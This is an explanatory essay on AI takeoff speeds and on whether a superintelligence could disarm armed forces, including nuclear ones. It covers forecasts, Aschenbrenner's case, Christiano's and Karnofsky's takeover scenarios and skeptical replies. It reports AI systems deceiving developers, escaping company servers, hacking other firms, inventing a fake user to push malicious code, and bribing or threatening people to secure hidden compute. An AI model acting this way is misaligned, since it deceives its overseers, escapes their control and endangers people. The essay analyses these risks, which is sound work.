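# Could AI move quickly from human-level ability to superintelligence able to disarm a military?

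## What the claim says and the terms it uses

The claim that artificial intelligence (AI) could move quickly from human-level ability to something no army could resist has two parts. The first is that once AI matches humans at most mental work, it could become far more capable than any human within months or a few years. The second is that such a system could leave armed forces, including nuclear ones, unable to resist it or whoever directs it.

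A person can accept either step and reject the other. An engineer might expect AI to surpass every living scientist within a year of matching them, but doubt that any amount of intelligence could find a missile submarine in the open ocean. A naval officer might be sure that a superintelligent AI could disable any fleet, but think that progress from human level to that point will take forty years because chip factories are slow to build. Speed does affect the second step in one way, because slower progress gives armed forces and rival countries time to adapt.

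### AGI, superintelligence and the milestones forecasters use

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all mental tasks about as well as a capable human. Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at nearly all mental tasks.

The term "AGI" is too loose to put a date on. *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast by AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, cites a 2023 survey of AI academics. Their median answer was 2047 for when machines working without help would beat people at every task, but 2116 for when it would be possible to automate every human job completely, a gap of 69 years between two descriptions that sound much alike. The looseness also distorts estimates of how long superintelligence would take to follow. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026), the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra notes that people who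 expect AGI within a year or two tend to mean something milder by it. They are counting from an earlier point, so they seem to expect a longer wait for superintelligence than they really do.

The AI Futures Project has mostly dropped the term and forecasts narrower milestones. The earliest of the main ones is the automated coder. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) say an AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. An automated coder can build any experiment a researcher asks for, but it may be a poor judge of which experiments are worth running. Forecasters call that judgement research taste, which also includes choosing research directions and learning from results.

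A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) has research taste as well as coding skill. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it as AI that a company would rather rely on alone than have the world's best human researchers working without AI. Once it exists, AI research no longer needs people. Before then, the usual measure is labour uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies the work researchers get done per day.

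Top-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI, extends the standard from AI research to virtually all mental tasks. It is better than top human experts at them, though some versions of the definition require only that it be as good. The AI Futures Project's test is whether the system, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, could fully automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States. It doesn't have to do all of these jobs at once, as long as it could do any tenth of them using half of the country's AI computing power.

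The same model has a still higher bar for superintelligence, which must be twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median professional. But the group's November 2026 forecasts focus on SAR and TED-AI, so TED-AI serves as a working stand-in for superintelligence. Lifland and colleagues expect a SAR in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown, and put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35 to 65%. Kokotajlo and colleagues also use "AGI" to mean TED-AI in their charts, so readers comparing forecasts have to check what "AGI" means in each one.

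### How AI could speed up its own progress

The mathematician I. J. Good described the basic mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could then design an even better one. He called the result an "intelligence explosion" and the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make". The passage is only about intelligence and contains nothing about weapons.

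Good's loop is now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. The loop can begin before AI surpasses people at everything, because skill at AI research is enough to start it.

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) divide the loop by what the AI improves. If it improves software, meaning algorithms, data and training methods, the main delay is the roughly three months it takes to train a new leading model. If it improves chip designs, factories must adopt the new technology and then produce a stock of chips, which takes many months. If AI and robots build more factories to make more chips, each factory takes years. They expect AI to take over software research first, because that work is entirely virtual and happens inside AI companies.

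A software intelligence explosion is a period of accelerating AI progress that comes from better algorithms and data alone, with no added chips. Most versions of the claim that superintelligence could follow AGI within months depend on such an explosion, because other sources of AI progress are too slow.

Researchers compare gains from software with gains from chips using effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a company doubles its chips and also finds a training method that needs a fifth of the computation for the same result, its effective compute rises tenfold. Davidson and colleagues estimate that in recent years a thousandfold rise in effective compute has produced about one jump in ability the size of the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, or from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

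A loop of this kind does not have to accelerate. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) set the terms of much of the later debate, wrote the problem as a fraction, which *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, gives as follows:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort. The higher it is, the less the system improves for a given amount of work. Once AI does the research, each improvement increases optimization power. But researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, so recalcitrance rises too, and the outcome depends on which grows faster. Current work frames the same question using the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort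 doubles once.

### Two ways to measure a takeoff

Takeoff speed is how long it takes to get from AGI to superintelligence, or to the large effects superintelligence would have on the world. It is separate from when AGI arrives. METR, a group that measures the abilities of AI systems, published *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), which uses "timelines" for the time until a SAR and "takeoff" for the time from a SAR to superintelligence.

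Bostrom measured takeoff by the AI's own ability. According to a summary by the research group AI Impacts, he called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. The takeoff in the claim examined here is moderate on that scale, though most people now would call it fast.

The other approach measures what happens outside the data centre. It grew out of a 2008 debate about the intelligence explosion between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought that one project could start small, improve its own AI and overtake the rest of the world. Hanson expected many modest improvements from many firms, which would trade with and copy one another, so that no single project pulled far ahead. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano later took up the gradualist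 side, reviving some of Hanson's arguments and adding new ones, according to the essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that a slightly worse version of a thing is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AGI first, and it will already transform the world. He proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output, the total value of everything the world produces in a year, doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year.

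Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year. World output now grows at around 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years, so Christiano's "slow" takeoff would still be the fastest growth in history. A fast takeoff by this test would skip the four-year doubling. AI Impacts looked for past cases in which output doubled over some period without first having doubled over a period four times as long, and found them only before 3000 BC.

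Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff, rather than a gradual one, at about one in three. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Christiano was predicting very rapid progress soon, with a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months. That timetable leaves little room for a four-year doubling beforehand.

One weakness of measuring by output is that AI can improve gradually and still affect the economy suddenly, as a forum post titled *a slow takeoff might still look fast* points out. In an invented example, AI accounts for 1 unit of a world output of 100. AI's part grows tenfold every year and the rest grows by 3%. Total output is 112 after one year, 205 after two and 1,108 after three. The first one-year doubling begins early in the second year, and output had grown by only about a quarter in the four years before that. This counts as a fast takeoff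 under Christiano's test, even though AI's growth rate never changed.

Cotra also prefers to look at effects in the world, but measures them by progress in physical technology. The baseline is the average pace at which people have improved technologies such as batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft over the past 20 years. The measure is how many years of progress at that pace each calendar year would bring if AI took over all the thinking in those fields.

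On the fast view, the count barely rises for some months while AI improves its own software, and then centuries of progress arrive within months or even days. On the slow view, AI needs robots and factories to keep improving itself, so physical change appears earlier and builds over several years. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt the danger expect no takeoff at all and think AI will speed up research modestly or just keep it from stagnating.

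This second kind of measure matters more for the military question. A superintelligence that exists only as software has to rely on existing weapons and networks, or on people it can persuade, but one that has had automated factories for a few years might have its own weapons.

### Decisive strategic advantage

The idea of a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom made central, links the two steps. It means a lead large enough to overcome all opponents, whatever they do. The holder could be a government, a company or an AI system, and it might never use the advantage. Bostrom thought one project could get that far ahead mainly because takeoff would probably be quick, leaving others no time to catch up. Cotra says a six-month lead in AI is probably decisive if it produces a lead of centuries in weapons technology. If AI only makes research somewhat faster, the lead in weapons technology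 would be only about six months.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that even a gradual takeoff could give one project a decisive advantage, by analogy with the Industrial Revolution. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and Kokotajlo judged that several times in the past 300 years the strongest country could have beaten the entire world of 30 years earlier. A 30-year lead would have been decisive, though no country got one. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent lead shrinks to between 3 years and about 4 months, and technology projects quite often have leads of that length. Spies and leaks would reduce the lead, but they depend on people and institutions that would not speed up tenfold. He put the chance that one project could gain a decisive advantage this way at 30% or more.

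Kokotajlo later found a mistake in this. When everyone innovates ten times faster, a rival also closes a given gap in ideas ten times sooner, so a lead measured in time shrinks unless the leader makes most of its own discoveries. He compared the race to two cars accelerating along a slip road with a strong wind behind both. The wind stands for discoveries available to everybody, and the more of the cars' acceleration comes from it, the fewer seconds separate them when they reach the motorway. He still thought a decisive advantage was "probably" more likely than in past eras, and that a project doing something like 30% of the important research by itself might get one. In a gradual takeoff, then, the danger depends on how much of the progress happens inside one organisation and stays there.

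### What disarming a military could mean

A decisive strategic advantage is a demanding standard because it means having an advantage over every opponent at once. Disarming one country's forces is a smaller task, and there are several quite different ways to do it.

The most literal way to disarm a military is to destroy its weapons, which takes physical force and knowledge of where the weapons are. How thorough the attacker must be depends on the weapon. An army that has lost nine-tenths of its tanks has probably lost the war, but a country with a handful of nuclear missiles left can still destroy cities. An attack meant to destroy an opponent's nuclear forces before it can use them is called a counterforce strike. A country that can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike has second-strike capability.

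Disabling a weapon makes it unusable without destroying it. For example, an aircraft's software might not start, or a missile crew might be unable to receive an order because its communications are down. The owner can often repair the damage, so its importance depends on how long it lasts and whether the attacker is ready to act in the meantime.

An attacker gains more by taking control of weapons than by disabling them, because the attacker can then use them. An attacker could take over a drone through the remote link that carries its commands, but a rifle has no such link.

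Finally, commanders can stand down while keeping their weapons. They might do so because of forged orders, blackmail, persuasion, or the demonstration of a weapon that makes fighting look pointless. A political takeover could have the same effect, since the armed forces would keep their weapons but take orders from someone new. Kokotajlo has said that he pictures a company taking over the United States government through lobbying and activism with the help of advanced technology, plus "maybe some skullduggery", rather than fighting a war against the country. He usually supposes that AIs the company built or bought have taken over the company first.

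## The case that superintelligence could come within a year or two and overpower armed forces

People who accept both steps of the claim usually argue that there is no reason for AI to stop improving when it reaches human level. Once it can do an AI researcher's job, they say, a company can run millions of copies of it and make a decade of progress in a year or less. They think the resulting superintelligence can invent weapons, break into networks and manipulate people so well that existing armed forces can't stop it.

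Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this whole argument in June 2024 in his essay series *Situational Awareness*. Paul Christiano had argued for a gradual takeoff, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. In November 2026 both moved much closer to Aschenbrenner's view, and they now say superintelligence could arrive within about a year.

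### Human level is no natural ceiling

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that Yudkowsky co-founded, defends the first premise in *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025). MIRI points out that when people have found a way to automate a computational task, computers have generally gone on to do it far better and faster than any human. AI spent little or no time at the level of top professionals in board games and predicting the shapes of proteins before surpassing them.

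Go is the main example Bensinger and colleagues give. Within about a year, AI went from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. AlphaGo Zero, a later program that learned only by playing against itself, started with no knowledge of Go strategy and was superhuman after three days. Bensinger and colleagues expect something similar once AI matches the generality of human thought. They say AI would then probably soon far surpass people in every capacity, including military capacity.

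AI's record in Go shows that the best human performance isn't a barrier. It is weaker evidence about how fast AI could improve elsewhere, because a Go program can quickly play millions of practice games and the rules determine who won. A system learning to run a war or a chip factory gets far fewer attempts and waits longer for the results.

### A hundred million AI researchers

Aschenbrenner's argument about speed in *From AGI to Superintelligence* starts from the fact that a company that has trained one AI researcher can run as many copies of it as its chips allow, whereas each human researcher has to be trained separately.

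Aschenbrenner estimated how many AI researchers could be running in 2027, when he expected companies to have tens of millions of chips equivalent to the A100, an Nvidia AI chip. Each cost about $1 an hour to rent. At the prices of the time, $1 bought about 33,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) from GPT-4 Turbo. Thirty million chips would therefore produce about a trillion tokens an hour. If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, that output matches the thinking of about 170 million people working day and night. Aschenbrenner rounded this to 200 million and set half the chips aside for experiments, which left 100 million researchers, compared with a few hundred at a leading AI company at the time.

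Each copy could also read every paper in the field and share what it learned with all the others. A company could instead run fewer copies faster, perhaps a million at 100 times human speed, each doing a year's work in a few days.

This calculation makes the big assumption that a token of AI output is worth a token of human thought. But Aschenbrenner's conclusion requires only a small part of the extra labour to turn into progress. By his estimate, better algorithms were already making AI training about three times as efficient each year, which adds up to a factor of 100,000 over ten years. If a million times more research effort made this progress only ten times faster, a decade of gains would take one year. He thought gains of that size would take an AI already as good as an expert researcher through another jump like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he compared to going from a preschooler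 to a smart high-school student.

### Aschenbrenner's answers to the bottlenecks

The objection he took most seriously is that AI research depends on experiments, which require chips. A hundred million researchers with no more chips than before might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

Aschenbrenner agreed that this rules out an overnight explosion, but thought automated researchers could get at least ten times as much out of the same chips. They could test ideas at small scale, as people often do already. The first transformer, the design behind modern language models, was trained on eight chips in a few days. They could also spend the equivalent of years checking code before running it. People he knew at AI companies told him that avoiding bugs and running only the most informative experiments would cut the computing needed for most projects by a factor of 3 to 10.

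His friend James Bradbury had a good reply to this. Tens of thousands of academics already work on machine learning, yet they contribute little to progress at the leading companies, which Bradbury attributed to a lack of chips. Aschenbrenner answered that most of them had been working on other problems and didn't know what the companies knew. That could well be true, but the academics also lacked chips, so we can't tell from their record which of these held them back.

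Another objection is that AI might automate 90% of a researcher's job but not the rest, so progress would still be limited by how fast people work. Aschenbrenner expected this to delay superintelligence by a couple of years at most. He sketched a schedule in which AI makes research 1.5 to 2 times faster in 2026 or 2027, at least 3 times faster a year later, and at least 10 times faster by 2028 or 2029, with superintelligence following by the end of the decade.

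Ideas also get harder to find. He estimated that algorithms had improved about a hundredfold over four years while the research staff of a leading company grew perhaps tenfold. After another four years, keeping up that pace might take thousands of researchers, far fewer than 100 million. Even if the process couldn't sustain itself forever, he thought such a large one-off increase in labour would advance AI a long way before progress slowed. He expected the move from fully automated research to vastly superhuman AI to take about a year, though it could take a few years or only a few months.

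### Why Patel changed his mind

Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI as good as the best human AI researchers is at most a couple of years away, and might be only months away. He expects AI to match the best experts in every field soon after, by 2030 and possibly as early as 2027.

Part of his evidence comes from inside the AI companies. For example, METR concluded that Anthropic was making progress on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. That speedup is near the first stage of Aschenbrenner's schedule, though it applies to only one company and one kind of task.

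But progress in mathematics moved Patel most. In 2023 language models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2024 they could barely solve any problems from a high-school competition, and in 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In the autumn of 2026 an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous open questions with a million-dollar prize for each.

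The philosopher Toby Ord points out that these successes are mostly proofs and counterexamples, and that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or opening up new fields. Patel accepts this but thinks it matters less for AI research. Mathematicians want to understand things, so a new concept can be worth more to them than a hundred settled conjectures. An AI company mostly wants to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model better, and it can find out by testing the change.

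He gives the example of the transformer, published in 2017. Other researchers had already worked on attention, its central mechanism, and Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks somebody could have put the pieces together two years earlier. On this view, an AI system that could draw on all the related work and try thousands of combinations could make a lot of progress.

A computer can check a proof with little time or computing power, but finding out whether a training method still works in a very large model can take months and a great many chips. AI's work in mathematics is therefore better evidence that it can quickly produce and test small ideas than that it can quickly confirm large ones.

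In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) called it "totally wrong" to think a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work, because models still lack basic learning abilities. His forecast depends on automated research fixing those gaps.

### From a technological lead to a military one

Aschenbrenner then argues that superintelligence would speed up weapons research, just as automated researchers would already have sped up AI research. He imagines the military progress of the twentieth century happening in less than ten years, with a country going from horses and trenches to tank armies in a couple of years and to nuclear missiles a couple of years later.

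Aschenbrenner used the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate how much such a lead matters. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the US-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. The Iraqis had also had time to dig in, and attacking a dug-in force normally takes three to five times as many soldiers. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

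Aschenbrenner estimated that the coalition in the Gulf War had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He attributed its victory to guided weapons, early stealth aircraft and better sensors, all of which the Iraqis could have understood. He argued that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could produce a military gap of the same size. If the intelligence explosion were fast enough, a lead of months might be enough, because the leader could move from roughly human-level AI to something far better in that time.

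He thought the advantage would probably hold even against nuclear weapons. Better sensors might find the quietest submarines and the mobile launchers that countries rely on to survive a first strike. Millions of mouse-sized drones might slip across a border and sabotage the weapons. Robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for every missile an opponent could fire. An attacker with all these capabilities could strike an opponent's nuclear forces without fearing retaliation.

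The Gulf War doesn't test this part of the argument. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the coalition could win without destroying all of Iraq's weapons, and the coalition had already spent decades building its own weapons and training people to use them. Aschenbrenner describes what superintelligence might invent to use against a nuclear force, but he doesn't estimate how long it would take to build, test and deploy these inventions in secret.

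Aschenbrenner also described a route that needs no robots or new factories. He wrote that superintelligent AI could hack any undefended military, election or television system and persuade generals and voters. It could also design a biological weapon and pay someone to make it. He compared this to Hernán Cortés taking the Aztec empire of several million people with about 500 Spaniards. The comparison leaves out Cortés's many thousands of Indigenous allies and the smallpox that killed many of the defenders. The allies fit Aschenbrenner's point about persuasion, but they also mean that 500 people with better weapons didn't conquer the empire by themselves.

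### Enough AIs might not need to be superintelligent

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, thinks AI could defeat humanity without being superintelligent. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), on his blog *Cold Takes*, he argued that AIs of ordinary human ability could do so if there were enough of them and they worked together. By "defeat" he meant kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

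His estimate is based on how much more computing power it takes to train an AI than to run it. Using figures from an earlier report by Cotra, he calculated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is over 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces, including reserves, and roughly 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, rent more chips and find ways to run on less computing power, which could increase their number to billions.

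Karnofsky thought AIs would first look for an "AI headquarters", where they could run safely without people switching off their servers. They might bribe, deceive or threaten people into renting property and servers for them, so that the site officially belonged to humans. They might also take over a company's servers while faking the signs of normal work. From there they could develop weapons, build robots or break into other people's military equipment. Once the site was dangerous enough, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today.

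He asked readers to picture a population of skilled humans, about as large as ours and growing fast, living on another planet and trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. Most people would find that alarming, even though none of the attackers could fire a gun.

The comparison with the armed forces shows how much thinking the AIs could do but not how much they could destroy, since they begin with no tanks or aircraft. Karnofsky also assumed that the AIs would cooperate against people, and left the reasons for later. His reply to people who expect many companies and governments with AI to keep one another in check depends on this assumption. If the AIs all side with each other, it doesn't matter who owns them, but if they stay loyal to different owners, each owner has a smaller force and faces many rivals.

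### What Christiano now expects

Christiano gave three lectures in Toronto in November 2026 and then an interview to Patel. He had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but said he was speaking as a private citizen. His warning drew wide attention, and Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer who hosted the lectures, told the same audience that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

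Christiano's probabilities cover different events under different conditions. The one-year figures come from the interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), and the three-year figure comes from the first lecture, which Wells (2026) reported in *Driverless*.

| Event | Period | Condition | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence exists | One year | Developers don't slow down | Maybe 1 in 3 |
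| AI takeover | One year | None stated | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| AI takeover | One year | Full speed, without precautions that slow developers much | Significantly more than 10% |
| AI takeover | Three years | Development continues as fast as possible | "Something like a coin flip" |

The first number is about what AI could do, and the others are about what it would actually do. The 1 in 3 is also conditional on developers not slowing down, while the 10% allows for a slowdown, so dividing one by the other doesn't give the risk of takeover once superintelligence exists.

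In a takeover as he defines it, AI systems would pursue their own goals and run the world as humans do now. Anyone who tried to stop them, including the president, would have as little effect as a private person trying to stop the US military.

Patel introduced the 1 in 3 figure as the chance of a superintelligence "powerful enough to overthrow the government". In the interview, Christiano himself described AI that would be much better than humans at almost everything, and that people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling. Whether such a system could beat an army is a separate question, but he clearly thinks it could.

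The reasons he gave for changing his view were the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI and Anthropic systems had produced in about a month, and METR's findings at Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). His main short-term worry is that automation is quickly increasing both the amount and the quality of labour going into AI research, which is much the same mechanism as Aschenbrenner's.

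*Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarizes Christiano's scenario, in which a swarm of AI agents working inside an AI company gains effective control of the company and copies itself to outside computers. Billions of superhuman copies then take over the infrastructure of the internet and then overthrow the US government. Christiano thinks all of this could plausibly happen within 6 to 12 months, though he stresses how uncertain the timing is.

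The opening of this scenario has a small-scale precedent. AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, soon reached the internet, and were hacking other companies by July, as Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) recount in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*. The best-known victim was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

Christiano's account of the later stages relies a good deal on confusion. In a lecture quoted in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), he said that an AI working against a government could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against one another. If the government then tried to shut the AI down, ordinary people might not be able to tell whether the AI, the government or a technology company was to blame.

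He also described a British government safety test in which a Claude agent posted malicious code to a software project. When the human maintainer obstructed it, the agent invented a second user to vouch for the code. Christiano has the same tactic in mind, though a volunteer programmer is far easier to fool than a general staff.

The last stage, from controlling networks to controlling soldiers and weapons, is the least detailed in these accounts. Cotra writes that by the time a rogue swarm controls an AI company and the development of its future systems, governments and militaries may depend fully on those systems. If so, an AI wouldn't have to defeat the armed forces from outside, because it would already be running much of their equipment. Steckler (2026) quotes Cotra's passage to dispute it in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*.

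### How this differs from Christiano's gradual takeoff

In 2021, three years after his essay on gradual takeoff, Paul Christiano described on the AI safety podcast AXRP how people could lose control by delegating to AI. They would hand over more and more work until there might be 100 billion AI workers, which could then stop anyone who tried to reverse the change. In a later interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, he gave his timelines as a 15% chance by 2030 and 40% by 2040.

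Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, remarks that Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016, apart from the timing. In both versions, people lose control because they have handed the important work to AI. But in the newer one they do so mainly inside a few companies, and AI could go from having moderate effects to being superhuman in a few months. That would leave governments and armies less time to notice the danger and adapt.

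Christiano also doubts that developers could slow down safely. He thinks their security is weak enough that a rival could steal the models or the research behind them and continue the work. He wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they fix their security, which he thinks would take at least months.

### AI 2027

The most detailed published version of the case is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story about a fictional American company called OpenBrain whose competitors are three to nine months behind. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote it one period at a time, each following from the last, and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They chose 2027 because it was the single most likely year in their forecasts when they published, though their median dates were somewhat later.

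In the story, OpenBrain has an AI that beats the best human programmers by March 2027. It uses hundreds of thousands of copies to speed up its research, and by September it has one that also beats the best human researchers. The story then splits, and in the "race" ending the company presses on despite signs that its AI is deceiving it. It reaches superintelligence around the end of the year, about nine months after building the superhuman programmer.

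Armed forces matter in both endings but don't lose a conventional war in either. In the race ending, the AI encourages American fears of China, and the government lets it build robot factories and new weapons. China's AI does the same in China. The two AIs then arrange a peace treaty that serves their own interests, and in 2030 the AI that now runs everything kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Submarines survive the biological attack but have no country left to defend, and drones kill their crews along with the other survivors.

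In the hopeful "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain goes back to an older AI that people can monitor more easily and builds a superintelligence that stays under human control. The United States and China still arm themselves with AI-designed weapons before agreeing to a treaty. Later, the AI that China's nuclear-armed government relies on turns out to be disloyal. It undermines attempts to put down protests, and the government falls to a drone-assisted coup as a result.

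A scenario like this can show that a sequence of events is coherent, but every added detail makes the whole scenario less likely. Kokotajlo has kept his general forecast as the details become outdated. In the debate *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gave a probability of over 50% that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. His opponent, the researcher Ege Erdil, gave around 20%, even though his median date for full automation is 2040.

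### The premises and how to test them

The full case, from AI research to a disarmed nuclear power, needs these premises:

1. **AI can do the whole of AI research, including deciding what to try.** A direct test is to give an AI a research problem that people have recently solved in a way it hasn't seen, and compare its method with theirs.
2. **Much more research labour speeds up progress even when the number of chips stays the same.** If chips are the real limit, companies that automate most of their research should see only modest gains.
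3. **The gains continue until AI is superintelligent.** Researchers can look for early signs by measuring how much extra effort each further doubling of software efficiency takes.
4. **Skill at AI research carries over to other fields.** An AI that improves training methods should then also get better, without years of special training, at things like engineering, persuasion and military planning.
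5. **A lead in thinking turns into military power before others can respond.** This depends on how long new weapons take to build, how deeply an intruder can get into military networks, and whether rivals have similar AI by then.
6. **The attacker can deal with nuclear retaliation.** It would have to find and stop nearly every surviving weapon, or else keep the people in charge from using them.

Some versions of the argument need fewer of these premises. Karnofsky's doesn't require superintelligence, but it does require AIs that cooperate with one another against people. Christiano's takeover also requires that developers lose control of their systems, whereas Aschenbrenner's military argument works just as well if the AI obeys a government. A political takeover might not need the sixth premise.

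## The case that progress after human-level AI would be slower

Most serious doubters of a fast takeoff now accept that AI already does a lot of the work of AI research and will do more. They disagree with Aschenbrenner and Patel about what this will lead to. Some think automated research would hit diminishing returns long before superintelligence. Others expect the research to keep needing people, or think an AI could become excellent at AI research while staying mediocre at much else.

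In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams calls the better kind of doubt "responsible AI scepticism". A responsible sceptic doesn't dismiss language models as fancy autocomplete, predict that deep learning is about to hit a wall, or suppose that human abilities depend on something machines could never copy. Low forecasts of AI progress have a poor record. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters, who had proved unusually good at prediction, gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July 2025.

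One of Williams's own reasons for doubt is that changes as large and fast as the predicted ones almost never happen, so we should start by thinking the next one unlikely. That is a sensible starting point, but it isn't enough on its own, because similar reasoning would have led us not to expect the medal. But winning a medal early is a much smaller surprise than remaking the world in a few years, so people who foresaw the medal could still be wrong about the larger change.

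### A loop that may be too weak

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist who foresaw the solar and battery booms early on, rejects the premise that the gains from AI improving AI would continue until AI is superintelligent. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), he estimates that this self-improvement loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He accepts that AI is already helping to improve AI, and expects very rapid progress by the standards of nearly any other technology.

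A loop sustains itself if each improvement in AI leads to research that produces another at least as large. Suppose each improvement leads to another only a fifth as large. An improvement of 1 then brings a further 0.2, then 0.04 and so on, for a total of 1.25. If each is a tenth as large, the total is 1.11. In this simple picture, AI's help would add between 11% and 25% to the progress from other sources, and there would be no intelligence explosion.

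In his October sequel, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) gives most weight to figures from OpenAI showing that token use per researcher had risen 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran had grown only 1.6 times. If the tokens caused the whole increase, each doubling of AI use produced roughly 7% more experiments. OpenAI's models also needed human help on much shorter research tasks than their coding scores had suggested. Anthropic reported that more powerful AI had been key to maintaining the current pace of progress. Naam argues that companies need better AI, as well as far more money and chips, just to keep progressing at the same speed.

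Counting experiments is a rough way to measure progress. Experiments need chips, so the number might have stayed low however useful the AI was. A researcher with good AI advice might also run one informative experiment instead of three poor ones. Patel uses other figures from OpenAI to argue that AI is speeding up research. Over the summer of 2026, the top tenth of AI users among its researchers went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day to over $7,000. But these figures measure only how much AI the researchers used, while Naam at least compares an input with an output.

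Naam's claim in September that there were no signs of acceleration is out of date, because METR has since reported the speedup at Anthropic. A different version of his argument is consistent with the speedup. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) describes work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it costs more than the last. A company can go faster for a while by spending more, so acceleration alone doesn't show that the loop could sustain itself.

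Patel expects automated research to fit as much progress as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6 into a single year, but he offers no measurement of diminishing returns to set against Naam's, so his reply doesn't succeed. Naam's estimate has a weakness too. He based it on AI that works alongside people, and the loop might get stronger once AI no longer has to wait for them. Naam thinks diminishing returns would persist even then, but he calls his estimate tentative and points out that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

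*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows mathematically that growth that approaches infinity by a fixed date is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggested, but that AI could still improve faster than exponentially without it.

### How much a million copies would help

Aschenbrenner's argument relies on running enormous numbers of AI researchers at once. Naam argues that extra agents mostly help to get through many problems quickly. In the experiments he examined, the benefit on harder problems often shrank very fast as the number of agents grew. He doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest questions.

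Toby Ord reached a less discouraging result, summarised by Jack Clark (2026) in *Import AI 475*. He found that a swarm of four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as a single agent to reach the same performance. Each agent therefore used half as many tokens as the single agent, and because the four worked at the same time, the swarm could finish in half the time. More generally, multiplying the number of agents by ten improved performance as much as giving one agent 3 to 5 times as many tokens.

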